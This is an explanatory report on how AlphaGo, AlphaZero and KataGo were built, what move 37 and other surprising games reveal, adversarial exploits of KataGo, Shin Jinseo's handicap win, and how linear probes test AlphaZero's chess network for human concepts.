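# Human chess and Go concepts found after training inside AlphaZero and AlphaGo

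## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero were built, and what their makers could see

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are computer programs that play board games better than any person. DeepMind, an AI company that Google acquired in 2014, published them between 2016 and 2018. All three play Go, and AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Each program is built around one or two neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by hand. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's output.

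Chess players reason with ideas such as king safety, and Go players with ideas such as territory and influence. DeepMind's programmers put none of these ideas into AlphaZero, so researchers had to find out afterwards whether anything like them had formed in the network. They first studied the programs' games and later the numbers inside the network.

### Why nobody could search Go exhaustively

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones do not move, but a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess uses an 8×8 board and six kinds of piece, each with its own way of moving. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot escape, and many games end in a draw. Neither game involves luck or hidden information, so in principle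 a computer could find the best move by following every continuation to the end.

Chess and Go have too many possible continuations to examine them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts a Go game at about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, and a chess game at about 80 moves with about 35 choices. That makes roughly 10^360 sequences for Go and 10^123 for chess. For comparison, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) gives an estimate of 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

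Chess therefore can't be searched exhaustively either, yet a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Chess programmers could write a usable formula for judging a position without playing it out. Stockfish, an open-source engine that won the 2016 computer championship, worked this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes its evaluation as a weighted sum, v = φ·w, where φ is a list of features designed by people (material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety, possession of both bishops and so on) and w is the list of their weights. Anyone can look up how much king safety contributes to Stockfish's evaluation of a position. In Go, many researchers thought that no such formula was feasible.

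### Policy, value and search

AlphaGo's designers used trained neural networks instead of the formula. The policy network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, called the move's prior because it is assigned before any search. The value network takes in a position and estimates the game's outcome as a single number from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combine the two into one network with two outputs, the policy head and the value head.

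Monte Carlo tree search puts these outputs to use. It runs many simulations from the current position, and each simulation walks down the tree of positions that the search has built so far. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average evaluation from all earlier simulations that went through this move.
- P is the move's prior.
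- N is the number of visits that the search has made so far to all moves from this position together.
- n is the number of visits to this one move.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. AlphaGo used c = 5.

When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the network evaluates it and supplies priors for the moves from that position. The search then carries the evaluation back up the path, updating Q and n for each move. After the last simulation, the program plays the most-visited move, a choice that Silver and colleagues describe as less sensitive to outliers than taking the highest Q.

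Under this rule, a low prior makes the search try a move later but doesn't rule it out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the search has made 100 visits from some position, 80 of them to move A, which has a prior of 0.40 and an average evaluation of 0.25. With c = 5, A scores 0.25 + 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 81, or 0.497. Move B has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, so it scores 5 × 0.01 × 10 / 1, or 0.500, and the next simulation tries B. If B's evaluation is poor, say −0.2, its score falls to about 0.05 and the search returns to A. If the evaluation is good, the search keeps visiting B and may end up playing it. A move with a prior of 0.001 would have needed 10,000 visits to the position to get the same bonus as B.

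Search makes the program much stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played alone, always choosing the move with the highest prior, and 5,185 when it used search. With a gap of only 200 points, the stronger side wins about three games in four. Most of what follows about concepts concerns the network without search, which is a much weaker player than the one that beat the champions.

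### From human games to self-play

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human players. Its first policy network learned to predict the human's next move in games that strong players had played on an online server. The dataset had 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games, and the team held back a million of the positions for testing. The network predicted 57% of the test moves correctly, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

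DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network through self-play. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each batch an update made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. It won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had been trained only by imitation. DeepMind then used the copy to generate another 30 million games and trained the value network on one position from each, because in an earlier attempt that used many positions from the same human game, the network had memorised who won.

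AlphaGo's search worked better with priors from the imitation network than with priors from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider several promising moves, while self-play training pushes the network towards a single best one. AlphaGo's prior is therefore an estimate of what a strong human would play. Dean traces the well-known probability of 1 in 10,000 for move 37, AlphaGo's most famous move against the professional Lee Sedol, to this imitation network.

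AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, gave as the motive that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. Training started from random weights and random play. For every move in a self-play game, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations and recorded what share of the visits each move received. It then adjusted the network to make this quantity small:

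(z − v)² − π · log p

Here z is the actual result of the game, v is the value head's estimate, π is the list of visit shares from the search, and p is the list of priors. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) The first term pulls the value head's estimates towards real outcomes, and the second pulls the priors towards the search's visit shares. Better priors make the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target, and the cycle repeats. A prior in AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero therefore predicts the program's own search and carries no information about human habits.

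After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it, which suggested to them that self-play had led to a strategy different in kind from human play. The result is only suggestive, because a player can be worse at predicting human moves just by being stronger.

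AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook account, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The chess network trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, on 44 million self-play games, in about nine hours. In the full evaluation, reported by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

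| Version | Human games in training | Input to the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Yes | Stones plus hand-designed features | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Yes | Stones plus hand-designed features | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | Stones plus hand-designed features | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
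| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Stones and side to move | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero, chess (2017–2018) | No | Pieces and the state of the rules | Beat Stockfish, 155 wins to 6 |

### What people still designed

The phrase "no human knowledge" is a slight exaggeration even for the later systems. The details matter because a network did not learn a concept by itself if the concept was already in its input.

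The first AlphaGo's input included Go concepts as well as the position of the stones. Its policy network received 48 grids of numbers, each the size of the board. Some recorded where the stones were. Others gave the number of empty points next to each group, the number of stones that a move would capture, and whether a move would win or escape a "ladder", a chasing sequence that can run across the whole board. One grid marked moves that fill a player's own safe points as not sensible. These extra grids improved prediction accuracy only slightly, from 55.7% with just the raw board and move history to 57.0%. Still, finding a representation of ladders inside that network would show little, because people had put information about ladders in its input.

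AlphaGo Zero's only input was the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the side to move. Its designers also gave it the rules, a scoring method, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the meaning of a Go position. AlphaZero did not use symmetry, because chess pawns move in only one direction. Its chess input was 119 grids of 8×8, which recorded where each kind of piece stood over the last eight turns and how often the position had repeated, along with castling rights, the side to move and two move counters. Silver and colleagues list the remaining human contributions: the rules, a network shaped to fit a grid, a cap on the length of games, and a rough count of legal moves, which set the amount of random noise in self-play. The list does not include piece values, king safety, mobility or opening theory.

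### The chess network that researchers later examined

The main study of AlphaZero's internal workings is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), by a team at DeepMind and Google that included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. The team trained a chess network for a million steps, a little longer than the original AlphaZero.

That network has 20 layers between the input and the two heads. Each layer produces 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 in all, called its activations. The activations change with the input position, while the weights stay fixed. From the second layer on, each layer computes a correction from the previous layer's activations, adds it to them, and sets any negative result to zero. The policy head and the value head both take only the last layer's activations as input. The policy head turns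 them into probabilities for 4,672 conceivable moves (the program discards the illegal ones), and the value head turns them into one number.

The team saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 training steps. A million steps yield about a thousand checkpoints, whose play ranges from near-random to superhuman. Anyone with the checkpoints can input the same position to copies from different stages of training and compare their activations.

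### What the makers could and could not see

DeepMind had full access to the internals of these systems. Its researchers could print every weight (more than 20 million in a chess network of this size), all 327,680 activations for any position, and every count the search kept.

They published some of these numbers. For one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, the AlphaGo paper shows the value network's estimates for the leading candidate moves, the averages from the search, the priors, the share of simulations that went to each move, and the continuation AlphaGo expected. Fan Hui replied with a different move and said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. For a position from a game against Stockfish, Silver and colleagues show the AlphaZero search at five stages, from 100 simulations to a million. The search explored one pawn move, c6, but settled on another, d5.

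Displays like these show which move the program preferred and by how much, but they give no reason that a chess player would recognise. The value head might give the same rating of 0.6 to a position because the enemy king is exposed, because of a distant pawn, or because of some combination that no chess book has described. The activations do not explain the rating by themselves, because each of the 16,384 numbers in a layer corresponds to a square on the board but has no other label. Dean quotes a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". That is a fair description of the code, but the weights, which nobody wrote, are hard to interpret.

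*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, defines a concept as a function that gives every position a number. For example, "has both bishops" equals 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 if not. Mobility, a more complex concept, measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the concepts came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero had beaten. The definition is narrow, since a grandmaster means more by "king safety" than Stockfish's formula covers, but it lets researchers test for a concept by fitting a simple formula, known as a linear probe, to the activations and measuring how well it predicts the concept.

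The main probing studies examined AlphaZero's chess network with search switched off, so the moves favoured by the priors that McGrath and colleagues analysed are not always the moves the full program would play. They say their results are far from a complete understanding of the system. The evidence for Go is more indirect and comes mostly from the games that AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero played, training curves, and studies of other Go networks.

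## What move 37 and other surprising games reveal

Before anyone looked inside these networks, the games were the main evidence of what the programs had learned. If a program keeps winning with moves that experts would reject, it presumably has some knowledge that the experts lack. The best-known example is move 37 in the second of AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol, played in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo chose the move using both neural networks and search, and people have argued ever since about how good it was.

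### The move and the reactions to it

AlphaGo was playing Black. Lee had a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, with open board around it. On move 37 (counting both players' moves), AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to Lee's, on the side nearer the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge and usually leads to a trade in which the player nearer the edge gets territory along the side and the other player gets a row of stones facing the centre, which may help in later fights.

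How much territory a player gives up in that trade depends on the line. Pressing a third-line stone from the fourth line leaves the opponent a strip of territory two points deep. Pressing a fourth-line stone from the fifth leaves a strip three points deep, which strong players thought was too much to give away. Neuron Makers, an anonymous online account of the match, describes a long tradition of teaching players to make shoulder hits only on the third and fourth lines.

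In Cade Metz's *Wired* report on the match, reposted as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), one commentator called the move very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently thinking someone had relayed the wrong point. According to Quartz's *It's not a human move*, some onlookers suspected a glitch. Lee had left the room, and he took nearly 15 minutes to reply after he came back.

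Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier and now advised DeepMind, told Metz, "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move." He also called it beautiful. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." AlphaGo won the game.

These reactions are good evidence that professionals in 2016 would not have considered the move. They are much weaker evidence about whether it was a good move, and they don't show how AlphaGo arrived at it.

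### What "1 in 10,000" measures

After the game, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, looked up the program's numbers for the move. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human would play it. Google used the same wording in its statement after the match. A later Google DeepMind page shortens this to a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which could suggest that AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play the move.

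The figure is a prior from the network trained on human games, so it estimates how often the strong players on one online server, many of them amateurs, would choose the move in that position. It isn't a count of human games or an estimate of the move's quality. Metz's interpretation that no professional would play the move is slightly stronger than the figure justifies, although the professionals' reactions support him.

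Most Go positions probably contain many moves with priors as low as move 37's, and nearly all of them are bad. A position offers about 250 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would pick each one with a probability of about 1 in 250. That is 40 times the probability the network gave to a person playing move 37. Move 37 was unusual because AlphaGo's search selected it.

### Whether the idea lay in the network or in the search

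The search rule from the previous section, Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n), shows how the search can come to try such a move. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from AlphaGo's c = 5. Suppose the search has made 10,000 visits from a position. An untried move that almost no human would play, with a prior of 0.0001, gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1, or 0.05. The favourite, with a prior of 0.3 and 5,000 visits, gets a smaller bonus of 5 × 0.3 × 100 / 5,001, or 0.03.

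Whether the search tries it also depends on each move's average evaluation (Q), which the rule counts as 0 for an untried move. If the game is roughly level and the favourite's average is below 0.02, the next simulation goes to the untried move. If the favourite's average is a comfortable 0.25, the search doesn't try the other move until the position has had about 260,000 visits, assuming that half of them go to the favourite. A long search will therefore try very unlikely moves eventually, but much later when it already has a good one.

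After that first look, the prior hardly matters. Once the unlikely move has 3,000 visits, its bonus is below 0.00002. AlphaGo plays the most-visited move, and the unlikely move can only become the most visited if its average evaluation is better than its rivals'. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey likewise concludes that the real move's evaluation must have been very high to overcome such a low prior.

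In the 2016 program, that evaluation gave equal weight to two estimates. One came from the value network, which DeepMind had trained on self-play games. The other came from a fast playout, in which a small, crude policy trained on human moves played the game to its end in a fraction of a second and the program recorded who won. Silver and colleagues tested the version that beat Fan Hui and found that, using both estimates, it won at least 95% of its games against variants that used only one.

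The imitation network gave move 37 a low probability, and the case for the move came from the evaluations. The value network may have rated the position highly as soon as the search reached it, which would mean the idea was already in the network. Or the first evaluation may have been middling and risen as the search worked through the continuations, which would mean the search found the idea. A record of Q after one visit and after many thousands would help to distinguish these explanations, but the famous figure is only the prior. Silver told Metz that AlphaGo had discovered the move through "introspection and analysis", which fits either explanation.

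Evidence from a later program favours the network. KataGo is an open-source Go engine that learned by self-play, like AlphaZero. Its main developer, David Wu, writes in *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, that the policy head of a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. Wu adds that the position has no critical tactics to calculate. The plausible continuations are easy to see, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves, which Wu thinks no program could settle by brute force.

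KataGo is a different program, so this doesn't establish what happened inside AlphaGo. The comparison also shows that the question itself is difficult, because in this kind of self-play training the policy head learns to predict what the search will prefer. A move that an early version finds only by searching can become the policy head's top choice before any search in a later version. AlphaGo's priors stayed tied to human habits, so they couldn't incorporate anything its search discovered.

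Chance played some part too. When DeepMind released a teaching tool based on AlphaGo in 2017, it ran a separate search of 10 million simulations to estimate each move's winning chances. SiliconANGLE (2017) quotes DeepMind's explanation that the search is partly random, so a second run might pick a different move of similar value. Bailey similarly says that AlphaGo might not have played move 37 again in Seoul, even with the same networks.

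### How good the move was

Accounts of move 37's strength differ a lot. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) calls it decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls it exceptionally strong and uses it as the leading example of machine-unique knowledge, which is knowledge that a system has and people do not.

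Later engines rate the move as good but less important to the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, whose recommended line began with one other exchange of moves and then played the same point. Wu reports that modern engines' evaluation barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves. They rate Lee's reply as fine and other options for both players as about equally good.

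The engines' evaluations are more reliable here, because the engines are stronger than AlphaGo was in 2016 and their evaluations don't depend on who won. Move 37 was, by their evaluations, a good move that professionals of the time would not have considered, but it didn't decide the game. It can still be an example of knowledge that people lacked, but it is a weak one, because the move was only about as good as the alternatives and AlphaGo would probably have won without it.

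Wu also doubts that move 37 was different in kind from human experts' surprising moves. Top professionals sometimes find moves that strong amateurs would never consider, and Wu places AlphaGo further along the same scale. He doesn't expect anyone to explain move 37 usefully in words, because the reasons for it come down to a general preference for some positions over others.

### Habits that recur over many games

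A repeated preference is better evidence than a single move because it is unlikely to be due to chance. In Go, the clearest example is the early 3-3 invasion. Players often open by taking a "star point", which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can then invade at the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges. The invader usually secures a small territory in the corner, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers traditionally held that the wall was worth more this early in the game.

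Some versions of AlphaGo invaded early and often. By October 2017 professionals were trying the invasion in tournaments, as Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported, though without consistent success and without anyone fully understanding why it worked. A possible reason for the poor results was that people didn't know how to follow it up. If so, the invasion was only the visible part of what AlphaGo had learned, and the rest was in how it handled the positions that came afterwards. (Professional openings did change a great deal later on, as the section on teaching describes.)

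In chess, the fullest early study of AlphaZero's style was *Game Changer* (2019), a book by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a women's international master. They grouped AlphaZero's games by theme. One was the advance of the rook's pawn, the pawn that starts at the edge of the board. AlphaZero would push it towards the enemy king and often leave it there, taking away the king's escape squares for the rest of the game. Another was the long-term sacrifice. AlphaZero gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, without winning them back soon, to make its remaining pieces more active and restrict its opponent's.

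Human players already knew both ideas, but AlphaZero used them more readily and was prepared to wait longer for a benefit. Schut and colleagues describe a quieter example, in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue with a rook capture on that side, but AlphaZero retreats the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, yet in the researchers' analysis it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

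AlphaZero's results against Stockfish make it hard to dismiss these habits as mistakes. It lost only 6 games in the 1,000-game match, and in an earlier match of 100 games it won 28 and drew 72. But we can't tell from the scores which parts of its play were responsible. AlphaZero could have won because of its use of the rook's pawns, better endgames, or small gains in positions that no author would pick out for a book.

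A program's style of play is also limited evidence of how it evaluates positions. In *How AlphaZero Wins*, Mackenzie concluded from the games that AlphaZero judges a position as a whole, without breaking it down into material, space and pawn structure, and suggested that it may have no concept of a doubled pawn (two pawns of one colour on the same file, usually a weakness). The games can't support this conclusion, because a program might make the same moves whether its network doesn't represent doubled pawns at all or represents them accurately but gives more weight to something else on the board. The word "sacrifice" is also a human description, since it assumes that the pieces have set values, and nobody gave AlphaZero any.

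### Strong play without the concept

Lee beat AlphaGo in game 4, the day after it had secured the match. AlphaGo was ahead when Lee, on move 78, wedged a white stone between black stones near the centre. Google gave this move, too, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo played badly after that.

A low prior may have hurt AlphaGo here because the search uses the same rule for the opponent's replies as for AlphaGo's own moves, so it seldom examines replies that people seldom play. At the top of the tree, with tens of thousands of visits, the search eventually tries unlikely moves. A few moves further down, a position may have had only a few hundred visits, and the search may never try the one reply that refutes the line. The average value for the whole line is then too high. Professionals had called move 78 a "divine move", but it worked because AlphaGo misjudged the position. Aja Huang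 of DeepMind said later in 2016 that the policy network had failed to guide AlphaGo to the right continuation, and that a corrected version would answer the move accurately and keep its lead.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues exposed a much stranger failure in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of it. Their first attack won under the scoring rules that computer programs use, but one of the researchers acknowledged in a comment on a post by Gary Marcus that it would not have won under the rules people normally play by. The researcher still thought the result significant, because KataGo had trained only under computer rules.

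Their later attack also works under human rules. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could easily beat the attacker. A strong human player could also learn the trick and use it without a computer.

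Any competent amateur knows that a group dies when it runs out of empty neighbouring points and cannot be made safe, whatever its shape. KataGo's play fitted this concept almost everywhere, and rings are so rare in normal games that someone who had watched thousands of them would have said KataGo knew it too. The network may have learned something that matches the human concept only on common shapes, or it may have learned the right concept and failed to apply it to rings. The losses alone don't show which, but in either case KataGo reached superhuman strength without reliably applying a rule that most club players can state.

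Retraining has only partly helped. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that the well-known ring trick no longer works because KataGo's developers trained it on the positions it had been getting wrong. He expects that it has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. In a 2024 study, the group behind the attacks tried extra training on prepared positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. The defences seem to have patched individual cases more than they taught the networks the general rule.

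Other weaknesses appear without any attacker. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog about training KataGo on one very hard Go problem, lists large fights and unusual shapes as known blind spots of modern engines. Husna (2024) compared KataGo's choices with perfect play in endgame positions that a computer can solve, and found that it struggled against the exact solver. Solved positions make it possible to assess an engine without relying on expert opinion, but they exist only for small or nearly finished games, so they can't show whether a move like move 37 was correct.

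### Shin Jinseo's handicap match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, which was the most important condition. According to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, the organisers set it because the engine was stronger. Shin placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point instead of the usual compensation of about 7.5 points for moving second. Morse puts Shin's head start at 18 to 18.5 points.

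The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, followed by a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The organisers also stopped KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns, as 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). According to Morse, they had also switched off a mode that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

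At the start of the final game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99%, but an engine's estimate assumes engine-quality play from both sides. Morse mentions that FineArt, another top engine, gives professionals the same two stones in casual online games at a minute a move and wins about 90% of them. Shin's result was therefore a real achievement, but it came with a two-stone handicap and doesn't show that people have caught up with engines.

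In the first game, KataGo's opening move (move 3, counting Shin's two handicap stones) was so odd that Shin took it for an attempt to exploit him. By Morse's account, he became too cautious, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre. He resigned after 245 moves, 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. In the second game, he chose a long, complicated corner sequence that he had memorised, partly from studying KataGo's answers. It filled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin then survived a hard fight and won by 4.5 points, the first time anyone had beaten KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. In the third game, he avoided big fights and won by 11.5 points.

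In that last game Shin gave up only about 7 of his 18.5 points. Morse considered whether Shin could have kept an even game close, but said he didn't really believe it. His doubt is reasonable, because a player with a large lead gives points away on purpose to keep the position simple, and Shin could not have done that in an even game without falling behind.

Morse thought Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games of the match, and that KataGo was better at judging which of several good-looking positions was slightly superior. Wu had independently reached a similar view. He considers sharp tactics the weakest part of modern Go engines, where professionals can still occasionally outcalculate them, and says it is unheard of for a person to beat them through better long-term judgement. These are two people's opinions, although both have spent a lot of time with KataGo. If they are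 right, much of the Go knowledge that engines have and people lack is in the network's evaluations of positions, which come without an explanation.

### The limits of judging by surprise

Observers notice only a tiny, unrepresentative share of a program's moves. According to Morse, people usually lose to engines by slowly accumulating errors of perhaps a fifth of a point each, which no commentator would discuss. Five of these add up to a one-point mistake, which is almost severe at Shin's level. A collection of famous moves leaves out this part of an engine's knowledge, which may decide most games.

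A game's result also affects which surprising moves people admire. Move 37 came in a game that AlphaGo won, and it became a symbol of machine creativity. In a game it lost, AlphaGo made strange moves after move 78, and people called them errors. Both labels were probably fair, but someone who collects only the surprising moves that preceded a win will overestimate how often such moves reflect knowledge.

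People also tend to explain surprising moves after they know the result. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had watched the live broadcast, recalls that the commentators first suspected an input error, then didn't understand the move, then called it known to be bad, and finally showed grudging interest. Hassabis's remark about the stone's position a hundred moves later also relies on hindsight, since by that stage of a game many stones have turned out to be useful somewhere. Showing foresight would require a prediction recorded at the time, such as the continuation the search produced when it selected the move.

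Some surprises come from a program's goal or its settings. AlphaGo sometimes made moves that looked slack to professionals, giving up points for no apparent reason. People judge a game by counting points, but AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning regardless of the margin, whether half a point or twenty. A viewer might have concluded that it didn't understand endgames. KataGo also takes the score into account, and Morse says it no longer plays this way. KataGo's odd opening move against Shin remains unexplained. Morse first assumed that the handicap mode was on. When he learned that it was off, the remaining explanations were an extremely unlikely random choice or something he couldn't identify.

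Surprise depends on the observer. A network trained on human games assigned move 37 a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, while one trained on self-play assigned it about 1 in 4. A professional who has practised with engines for years might now consider the move, even though the 2016 program has not changed. Schut and colleagues raise the related problem that people studying AlphaZero's games pick out patterns using concepts they already have, which limits what they can find. An ordinary-looking move can also rest on reasoning that no person would recognise, and observers would not think to ask about it.

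## How to test a network for a human concept

AlphaZero's activations offer more direct evidence than its games of whether its network has a concept of doubled pawns, because very different networks can choose the same moves. If the network computes whether a position contains doubled pawns, a linear probe should be able to predict the answer from the activations. McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to AlphaZero's chess network for about 200 human concepts, and several later studies have copied or criticised their method.

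### Fitting the probe

The team first defined each concept as a function of the position. They took 93 of these functions from Stockfish 8. These functions score broad ideas such as mobility, threats and pawn structure, usually with separate versions for the middlegame and the endgame, and one returns Stockfish's total score for the position. The king-safety function combines the number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king with the pawns that shelter it. The team wrote another 116 functions for narrower ideas, such as whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen, or whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move.

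The team took the positions from 100,000 human games picked at random from the ChessBase archive. This let them test every checkpoint on the same positions, whereas the positions in AlphaZero's own games changed as it learned. After removing duplicates, the team drew 100,000 positions for fitting each probe, 30,000 for choosing its settings and another 30,000 for the final test. For a yes/no concept, they balanced the sets so that half the answers were yes. Otherwise a probe for a rare event could score well by always predicting no.

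The network processed each position, and the team recorded the activations of one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make this quantity small:

(1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

- N is the number of training positions.
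- zₙ is the list of activations for position n, and cₙ is the true value of the concept there.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights.

The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe relies on only a small share of the activations. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in the training positions. The team tried a few values of λ for each probe and kept the one that worked best on the 30,000 positions set aside for that purpose.

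For a yes/no concept, the probe also passes its sum through an S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A result above 0.5 counts as yes. In both cases, fitting changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. The fitted weights also define a direction in the layer's activations, called a concept vector.

The team fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this for checkpoints throughout training.

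### What the scores mean

For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which compares the probe's errors with the errors from always guessing the average. Suppose a concept has true values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four test positions, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. The probe's squared errors are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. Guessing the average, 1.5, gives squared errors of 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5. So r² = 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0.

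For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 85% gives 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70, and random guessing gives 0.

Neither score has a threshold above which a network "has" a concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and put more trust in comparisons. If the same fitting procedure scores much higher at one layer than at another, the difference must come from the activations.

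### Controls

A high score doesn't show that the network learned anything, because the concept might have been just as easy to predict without the network. The team therefore compared each score with three others.

Researchers also fitted probes to the raw input, the grids that record where the pieces stand. If a probe does as well on the input as on a deep layer, it didn't need the network's computation. This happens with a simple count of one side's material, because a probe can add up the pieces directly from the grids.

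The researchers also fitted probes to an untrained network with random weights. Even random weights combine the input squares in thousands of new ways, and a few of these combinations may happen to help a probe. A probe's success can be credited to training only if it scores higher on the trained network than on the random one.

The last control replaced the concept's values with random numbers. The probes scored zero at every layer, as they should. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes the same idea in the study of language models, where researchers subtract a probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on real ones and call the difference selectivity. If the difference is small, the probe may have succeeded through its own flexibility.

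This control was easy to pass in the chess study because every test position was new and its random label was unrelated to the board, so no probe, however flexible, could have predicted it. A score of zero rules out some mistakes, such as test answers leaking into the training data, but the probe could still be computing the concept itself from scattered information. The main protection against that is the simplicity of the probe, which can only add up weighted activations.

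### How a probe can reveal what was already in the input

The network computes every layer's activations from the input by fixed arithmetic, so no layer can contain information about the position that the input lacks. A linear probe can still predict a concept from layer 10 but not from the input, because it can use information only in certain forms.

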